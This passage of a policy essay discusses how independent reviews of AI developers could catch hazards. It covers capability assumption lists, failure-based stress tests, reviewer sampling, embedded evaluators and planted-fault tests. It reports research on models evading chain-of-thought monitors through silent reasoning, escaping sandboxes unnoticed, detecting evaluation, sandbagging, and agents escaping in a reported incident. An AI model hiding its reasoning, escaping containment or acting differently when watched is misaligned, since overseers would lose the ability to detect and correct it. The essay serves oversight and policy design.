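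The clearest result comes from mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for models the institute tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

This matters for any review that relies on transcripts. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned why the agents acted as they did largely by reading what the agents had written to themselves. If a model can do the equivalent of 40 minutes' thinking without writing anything, a reviewer might see its actions without learning the reasons for them. This is an extrapolation from silent mathematics to silent scheming, which is a different skill, but it is hard to see why only harmless thinking would go unwritten.

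Models have also become better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and the institute has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can do. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

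Reviewers can't be sure they are seeing normal behaviour either. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

The decline is unlikely to be one company's mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better silent reasoning to improvements in the first stage of training and to some changes in how models are built. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI's measures were imperfect, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

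UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring as a core safeguard, and reading transcripts remains worthwhile, particularly for catching misbehaviour that takes a long time to plan. But reviewers will increasingly need to examine activations and train the model further as well, and the experiments with planted flaws show how difficult activations are to interpret. In the 2025 sandbagging game, the red team's models did not need to reason in writing about when to underperform. Taylor and colleagues thought this assumption was probably too pessimistic for models of the time, but it looks less so a year later.

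### The case for reviewing the whole company

Even a perfect test of a model could give a false picture of the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means examining one part, treating it as the whole, and drawing the wrong conclusion. In their view, risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and how a company makes decisions. A model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

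Suppose reviewers find that a model refuses every request to help with a cyberattack. But the company's engineers use a copy without that safeguard, and a careless contractor lets an outsider into an account with access to it. The test result is correct for the copy the reviewers tested, but the outsider now has one that will help with an attack. To find the problem, someone would have to ask which copies exist and who can use them.

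Some hazards depend on how organizations handle a model as well as on the model itself. The July 2026 incidents depended partly on how OpenAI's staff handled an alert and on the AI Security Institute's decision to give its agents internet access. The risk of theft depends on how well the company guards the model's weights, which the model's test scores don't show.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test models too, but they object to stopping there. They accept that a single audit may concentrate on one domain, provided that audits together cover everything. That is sensible but a weak guarantee while developers choose each reviewer and agree on each scope separately, because no one is then responsible for checking what the audits leave out.

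A wider review may also be shallower. The 13 people at Heysham 2 covered ten areas in less than three weeks, and they could rely on published standards for most of them. If an AI developer gives a small team a few weeks to examine its models, security, computing and management, the team may end up checking only the paperwork for all four.

### What can each kind of review establish?

One clear success in a test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, which is the main thing a process audit cannot do. If a model breaks into a realistic network without help, the company was wrong to conclude that it couldn't, however carefully it reached that conclusion. A test can also show that a model deceives or cheats in some circumstances, including some that its developer had not thought to check.

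Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence, as Cedar and the secretly loyal models show. Its strength depends on what the testers tried, so a reviewer should hesitate to call a model safe after a few weeks of asking it questions.

A process audit can establish facts that testing the model would not reveal: which models the company runs internally and with what safeguards, whether staff ran the tests they promised, who receives an alert, and whether that person can stop a training run. It can also find mistakes in training, such as the misconfigured graders at OpenAI and Anthropic, though only tests can show how such a mistake affected the model.

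## Which design features would make a review less likely to miss these hazards?

Reviewers are more likely to catch a wrong belief about a model if the developer has written it down, along with a test that could refute it. Nobody can write a test for a hazard that no one has recognised, but a company can still find out what would happen if one of its safeguards failed. A host has less influence over a review if the reviewers choose their own samples and can tell the public what the host refused to show them. Most of these ideas have precedents in nuclear safety, banking or auditing. There is much less evidence that they work in reviews of AI developers, because few such reviews have used them.

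### Assumptions that reviewers can refute

To catch a wrong assumption, a reviewer has to ask what must be true of the model for a safeguard to be enough. A developer can make this easier by keeping a list of its capability assumptions, with an entry for each belief that a safeguard depends on. Each entry needs a result that would prove the belief wrong and a condition that ends its validity. Two invented entries might look like this:

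| Safeguard | Capability assumption | Result that would refute it | When the entry lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring of customers' requests | The model cannot break into a defended company network unaided | One success in 100 attempts, with good tools and the model's safeguards off | New model, more training, better tools, or 90 days |
| A monitor that reads agents' written reasoning | The model cannot plan a long deception without writing the plan down | It solves equally hard planning puzzles without writing anything | New model or any change to how the company trains it |

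The first entry specifies 100 attempts because, if only ten are made and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If all 100 fail, the limit is about 3%. The developer should also say what success rate it could accept.

When an entry lapses, the developer should go back to the stronger safeguard until someone repeats the test. Otherwise, staff in a hurry to release a model will probably treat the old result as good enough.

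British guidance on nuclear safety cases is a useful precedent. Specialists who did not write a safety case examine it before the operator relies on it for an important change. Unlike an OSART team, they are supposed to look for flaws in the argument that the plant is safe. But they often work for the operator or one of its contractors, so they are better protection against honest mistakes than against a company that wants a particular answer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also expects the safety case itself to identify where it is optimistic or uncertain, and how much that matters.

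Brundage and colleagues want every AI audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that definite claims help. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold, so METR could argue in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather outsiders produced new evidence, as scientists do, than checked off existing claims. This is a fair warning against relying too much on the list. If nobody knows how to test whether a model would try to escape human control, staff will fill in that cell with a weak test. Writing "no known test" would be more honest,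 and a reviewer would learn a lot from it.

The list would also take work to maintain. A developer with 30 assumptions and four new models a year would have to run 120 tests a year. Its lawyers may also worry about a written record of assumptions that turn out to be false. The more serious limitation is that staff can only list assumptions they know they are making. Reviewers could partly correct for this by drafting their own list from the safeguards before seeing the developer's, then comparing the two.

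### Stress tests that ignore the cause

Engineers usually begin a safety analysis with a cause, such as a flood, and work out what it would break. After Fukushima, European countries also started with the failure. They assumed that a nuclear plant had lost its electricity or cooling water for a long time, whatever the reason, and asked how long the plant could withstand the loss and what staff could do.

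The European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012) describes these stress tests, in which seventeen countries took part. Operators assessed their own plants by the end of October 2011, and national regulators reviewed those assessments by the end of December. Experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. They sent more than 2,000 written questions, met in February 2012 to compare the countries topic by topic, and visited one plant in each country in March. Those plants had 43 reactors, about 30% of the total in operation. The organisers published all the reports, including those by the operators.

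The tests showed that for most reactor designs, the core would begin to heat up after about 1 to 10 hours without AC power if nobody intervened. The reviewers recommended mobile generators and pumps, stored where a disaster would not destroy them. The tests also examined the hazards that plants were designed to withstand. Almost every country protected its plants against at least the flood expected once in 10,000 years, but the Tihange plant in Belgium was protected only against a 400-year flood. Over 40 years, a plant has about a 10% chance of a flood that exceeds a 400-year limit, compared with 0.4% for a 10,000-year limit. Belgium planned to adopt the 10,000-year standard.

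Aircraft crashes are the best evidence that a review can ignore the cause of a failure and still be effective. The common test plan did not explicitly include crashes, yet the European Commission judged that the work on lost power and cooling had covered much of their indirect effect. War is another example. Ukraine took part in the tests, and since 2022 fighting has repeatedly cut off outside power to its Zaporizhzhia plant. Few people in 2011 would have listed fighting as a possible cause, but the plant still needed to be ready for a long power cut.

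The method also had a weakness that AI developers could easily repeat. Most countries asserted that their plants had enough margin against earthquakes and floods worse than those they were designed to withstand. Only a few calculated the "cliff edge", the point at which a slightly worse event would cause a much worse failure. The Commission complained that the other countries had given no verifiable information for judging possible improvements. A stress test therefore needs to produce a number that someone else can check.

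#### A stress test for an AI developer

Suppose a company tests AI agents in a sealed environment. The reviewers assume that the seal has failed, without asking how, and work out how long the company would take to stop the agents.

| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic alert goes off | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| The on-call engineer reads it, after a night's sleep | 9 hours | 10 hours |
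| A manager with the authority to stop the test agrees | 4 hours | 14 hours |
| Engineers shut down every agent | 2 hours | 16 hours |

If the agents could break into another company's systems in six hours, this company would be ten hours too slow. A night shift could cut the second step to one hour, and letting the on-call engineer stop the test would remove the third. The total would then be four hours, which is fast enough.

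Next, the reviewers assume that the agents need only one hour instead of the estimated six. The company's four-hour response is now too slow, and faster staff would not help much because the alert alone takes an hour. The company has reached its cliff edge and needs a safeguard that works without anyone reacting, such as running the most dangerous tests on machines with no outside connection. The reviewers could then assume that no alert ever comes, and ask how the company would find out.

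Reviewers should measure these times instead of accepting the company's estimates. For example, they could have a harmless program send a signal out of the test environment and see how long staff take to respond.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can happen during a delay. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is almost 300 an hour, so a 16-hour response would allow about 4,700. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. For a stress test in June, staff would only have had to assume that some agents had got out, without imagining hundreds of them cooperating. The test would probably have exposed how slowly OpenAI would notice.

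Drills interrupt work, and fixing what they reveal can be expensive. They also miss any hazard that doesn't involve a safeguard failing. For example, a model might give millions of people slightly bad advice for a year while every safeguard works as designed.

### Reviewers from other fields, and room to change the scope

A reviewer with different habits can add more than another good reviewer who shares the others' blind spots. An accident investigator or a fraud examiner might ask questions that someone who has tested models for five years would not. Cotra adds that outside scientists have different incentives, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from moving fast than a company's employees would.

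The evidence for mixed teams is indirect, since nobody seems to have compared them with specialist ones at an AI developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes bringing in the consulting firm partly for its knowledge of how businesses use AI, and Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face. However, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in testing leading models as something evaluators need. That is sensible for a team as a whole, but if every member must have it, the team will come from the same few organisations as before.

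Outsiders also need time to learn the subject, and some of their questions will be naive. Two specialists and one outsider might be a reasonable mix for a small team.

An odd question is useful only if the reviewer can follow it up. The investigators at OpenAI could not do that when they heard about the agents' earlier messages. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change their scope as issues emerge and to set their own criteria instead of using the company's. The European stress tests allowed some of this. Belgium, Germany, Slovenia and the Netherlands extended their assessments to aircraft crashes, and the review teams visited eight more reactor sites in September 2012.

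Hosts will worry that an open scope has no limit. They could agree in advance to let reviewers spend, say, a fifth of their time on anything they like, or about two weeks of an 11-week review.

### Loosening the host's control

METR published a list in summer 2026 of what investigators need after a serious incident. According to The Decoder, they should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
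- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI tools to see, for example, how often similar incidents occurred in training

For a deeper investigation, METR also wants ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how it affected the model's behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the main model, so the list would have helped them most to explain why it misbehaved.

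Reviewers should choose which records they read, either at random or by a simple rule. If 1% of a company's transcripts show a dangerous habit, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the company picks the 300, nobody can calculate that chance, even if the company is honest. Financial auditors choose their own samples for much the same reason.

Random sampling is poor at finding very rare events, so reviewers also need to run their own searches. Sampling also requires a complete list, which reviewers can check against records the company keeps for another purpose, such as its bills for computing power. If the bills show 500 training runs and the list shows 460, reviewers can ask about the other 40. This comparison takes engineers' time and exposes more secrets, but it is probably the most valuable protection against both concealment and innocent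 omission.

Reviewers should choose whom to interview and meet them without a manager present. The company should also put in writing what staff may share, and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules. In a related scheme in American aviation, pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names and has no power to punish them. No one has tested such protections in AI reviews, but the dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI shows why employees might want clear rules. The company would have to accept some risk of leaks.

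Reviewers now have more freedom to publish at Anthropic. In the spring, the company had the right to veto METR's review but did not use it. Under the terms it announced in October, it can no longer block METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

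METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra points out that published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

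Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A host could also let a second reviewer read the unredacted version and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

Reviewers should publish a log of what they asked for and did not get, with the host's reason for each refusal. Such a log would have answered Senator Blumenthal's question about whether OpenAI refused any of the investigators' requests. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but such a table covers only what the reviewers saw. A log takes little work to produce, although METR found it difficult to describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed.

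If the host sets the fee, a reviewer who wants more work has a reason to be gentle. METR avoids this by taking no payment, but someone still has to fund the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks to answer essentially one question.

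Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The investment might relieve the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives Accenture a large shared project with a company it is supposed to criticise. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

All developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the reviewers. American nuclear operators already pay for most of the NRC's budget through fees, which they can't withhold after an unwelcome inspection. The NRC still overlooked the corrosion at Davis-Besse, so independent funding alone is not enough. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

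### Evaluators who stay inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law based on five principles, one of which is to keep evaluators embedded in AI companies. The law would require every leading developer to give them "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Anthropic committed to this voluntarily in September and announced in October that METR's team had started. The six evaluators have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools.

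Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff directly. This should help with both wrong assumptions and host control, because evaluators see evidence before anyone has selected it for them. They also save time because they are already familiar with the company. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to help improve future models, which is barely enough time for newly arrived reviewers to learn how the company works.

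METR's work at Anthropic is some evidence that access to non-public material is useful. A reviewer who saw only the public version of the August risk report would not have known that the private version expressed less certainty about the speed-up from AI.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

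Gyges is right about the evaluators' authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, so the comparison supports Amodei's proposed law better than it supports Anthropic's voluntary arrangement. The law would not remove the evaluators' social ties to the company, and people who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its beliefs about its models. Rotating the evaluators would help, but some of what they had learned would be lost.

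### A test of the reviewers

None of these features shows how many hazards a review misses. To measure that, someone has to hide known flaws and count how many the reviewers find. Airports test their security staff this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed the same method for software bugs.

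For an AI review, a third party could plant flaws in copies of the company's records and in test models, so that nothing dangerous reaches customers. For example, it could make a threshold look as if someone changed it after seeing the result, or include a test report that describes an older version of the model. The third party would keep a sealed list of the flaws and remove them all after the review.

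Suppose the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, or 60%. With so few flaws, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If they found 48 of 80, the interval would narrow to between 49% and 70%, but someone would have to invent 80 believable flaws.

Suppose the reviewers also find 9 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 9 are about 60% of the total. That gives an estimated 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real flaws, of which the reviewers missed 6. Using the ends of the interval gives a total between about 12 and 23. This range is too narrow, because it ignores chance variation in how many real flaws the reviewers find.

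An average detection rate can hide how much better reviewers are at finding one kind of flaw than another. Suppose the reviewers found all 10 of the flaws planted in paperwork but only 2 of the 10 planted in models, and that of the 9 real flaws they found, 7 were in paperwork and 2 in models. The estimated totals would then be 7 paperwork flaws and 10 model flaws, so the reviewers would have missed about 8 flaws, all in the models. Test results should therefore list each kind of flaw separately, along with the number of false alarms.

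This calculation does not cover kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant, and the people who plant the flaws work from what they know, just as the reviewers do. Suppose the company has the 15 flaws in the estimate and ten more of a kind that no one has imagined, which the reviewers have no chance of finding. The reviewers would still find 12 of the 20 planted flaws and 9 real ones, so the estimate would still be 15, as it would be with a hundred unimagined flaws.

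A planted-fault test can still show that a review is bad. If reviewers miss most of the planted flaws, even when these are of familiar kinds, their clean report deserves little weight. Experiments in which auditors searched models for planted behaviours have given discouraging results, but nobody seems to have published such a test of a full review of an AI company.

### Should reviews be compulsory?

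Tougher terms may lead to fewer invitations, which could cancel out the gain from better reviews. Suppose ten developers each have one serious hazard. With gentle terms, eight invite reviewers, who find 30% of those eight hazards, or 2.4 on average. With tough terms, only four invite reviewers, who find 60% of those four hazards, again 2.4 on average. In practice, the tougher reviews might find fewer, because the developers that drop out may well be the ones with the most to hide.

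If all ten had to accept the tough terms, the reviewers would find six. Even if companies cooperated less under compulsion and the reviewers found only 40%, they would find four.

These numbers are invented, but they show why compulsory review is attractive. Stanton quotes Amodei's warning that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if every other company behaved safely. Amodei's proposed law would also require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could stop a company from releasing a model or using it internally if the risk was unacceptable.

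Making reviews mandatory creates its own problems. A law has to say what companies must show, and some will show only that. Much of what reviewers learned at OpenAI came from researchers who volunteered it. Lawmakers also tend to require what is easy to check, as Illinois did when it required a process audit. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

There may also be too few qualified reviewers. If ten developers each had a review the size of METR's every three months, the work would occupy about 24 people full-time. METR's review covered only one question, so covering ten at each company would take about 240 specialists, who would have to keep their skills up to date as the models changed.

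Governments can also make mistakes or act for political reasons. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Before Fukushima, Japan's regulator had legal powers but did not review TEPCO's tsunami simulations. Legislation may also be slow to arrive. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

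A compromise would be to make hosting reviews compulsory but leave the methods to the reviewers. WANO's membership rules already require members to host reviews. For AI, a public body could choose the reviewers and guarantee their right to publish, while the reviewers decide what to test. Companies couldn't decline a review, but they wouldn't have a fixed list of questions to prepare for.

### When the reviewers come from a rival state

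The United States and China might one day want to check each other's AI developers, for instance to make sure both were keeping an agreement to slow down. Amodei supports coordinating with China on AI safety and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. But he also wants stronger protection for model weights and trade secrets, and wants to keep China from accessing advanced chips or foreign data centres. A company with those aims seems very unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator the access of an employee.

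Each side would have good reason to suspect the other's reviewers of spying. Staff could face prosecution for a careless answer, so interviews would reveal little. The host would also have a strong motive to hide its best model, whereas a company that invites METR usually wants at least some of the help.

False reassurance would also do more harm to a government than to a company. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe may find out later and withdraw it, but a government that slows its own developers because of a wrong report about a rival's developers could fall behind without knowing it.

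Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is secretly training a forbidden model, and its reviewers would detect such a model 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance falls to about 9%. If the rival chose what the reviewers saw and detection fell to 10%, a clean report would lower the chance only to about 18%. The government would have learned very little from the visit, but politicians could still present it as proof that there was no forbidden model.

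Reviewers who examine only the models that a rival declares could miss hazards in undeclared ones. IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in a similar way in the 1980s. They regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and reported no diversion. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

Arms control also has a partial solution. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could pick a missile at a base and count its warheads, which the host could cover first to hide their design. An AI version might let reviewers pick a data centre and check how much computing power each training run used, without seeing the training data or the model. Auditors would need something like this at AAL-4, but nobody has yet built the tools.

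Rivals could start by sharing information about hazards, which requires less trust. If one country's AI agents escape from a test because of a common mistake, that country has a selfish reason to warn the other, since an escaped Chinese or American agent could do damage in both countries. Each country could also run stress tests on its own developers and let the other watch.

| Feature | Failure it addresses | Precedent and evidence | Main cost | With a rival's reviewers |
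|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of capability assumptions | Wrong assumption | British nuclear safety cases; METR could dispute a definite threshold | Repeated tests for every new model | Each side would share only part, to hide what its models can do |
| Stress test | Unrecognised hazard, wrong assumption | European tests of 2011–12, which partly covered causes not on the list | Drills, and slower work afterwards | Among the easiest to agree on |
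| Reviewers from other fields | Unrecognised hazard | Indirect evidence only | Time to learn the subject | The host would vet every reviewer |
| Freedom to change scope | Unrecognised hazard, host control | Some use in the European tests | Less predictable for the host | Likely to look like spying |
| Samples chosen by reviewers | Host control | Financial audits | Engineers' time, more exposed secrets | Essential, with secret details covered |
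| Protected interviews | Host control | Aviation reports to NASA; untested in AI reviews | Risk of leaks | Weak, because staff could face prosecution |
| Right to publish and a log of refusals | Host control | METR's terms at Anthropic, with heavy redaction | Some risk to secrets | Reports would probably go only to the two governments |
| Payment not set by the host | Host control | Fees that fund the NRC | A levy and someone to run it | Each government would pay its own team |
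| Embedded evaluators | Wrong assumption, host control | Bank supervisors; METR's work at Anthropic | Evaluators may adopt the company's beliefs | Very unlikely |
| Planted-fault test | None directly; measures how often reviewers miss known kinds of flaw | Airport X-ray checks; experiments with planted behaviours | Many believable flaws to invent | Possible on test models that both sides supply |
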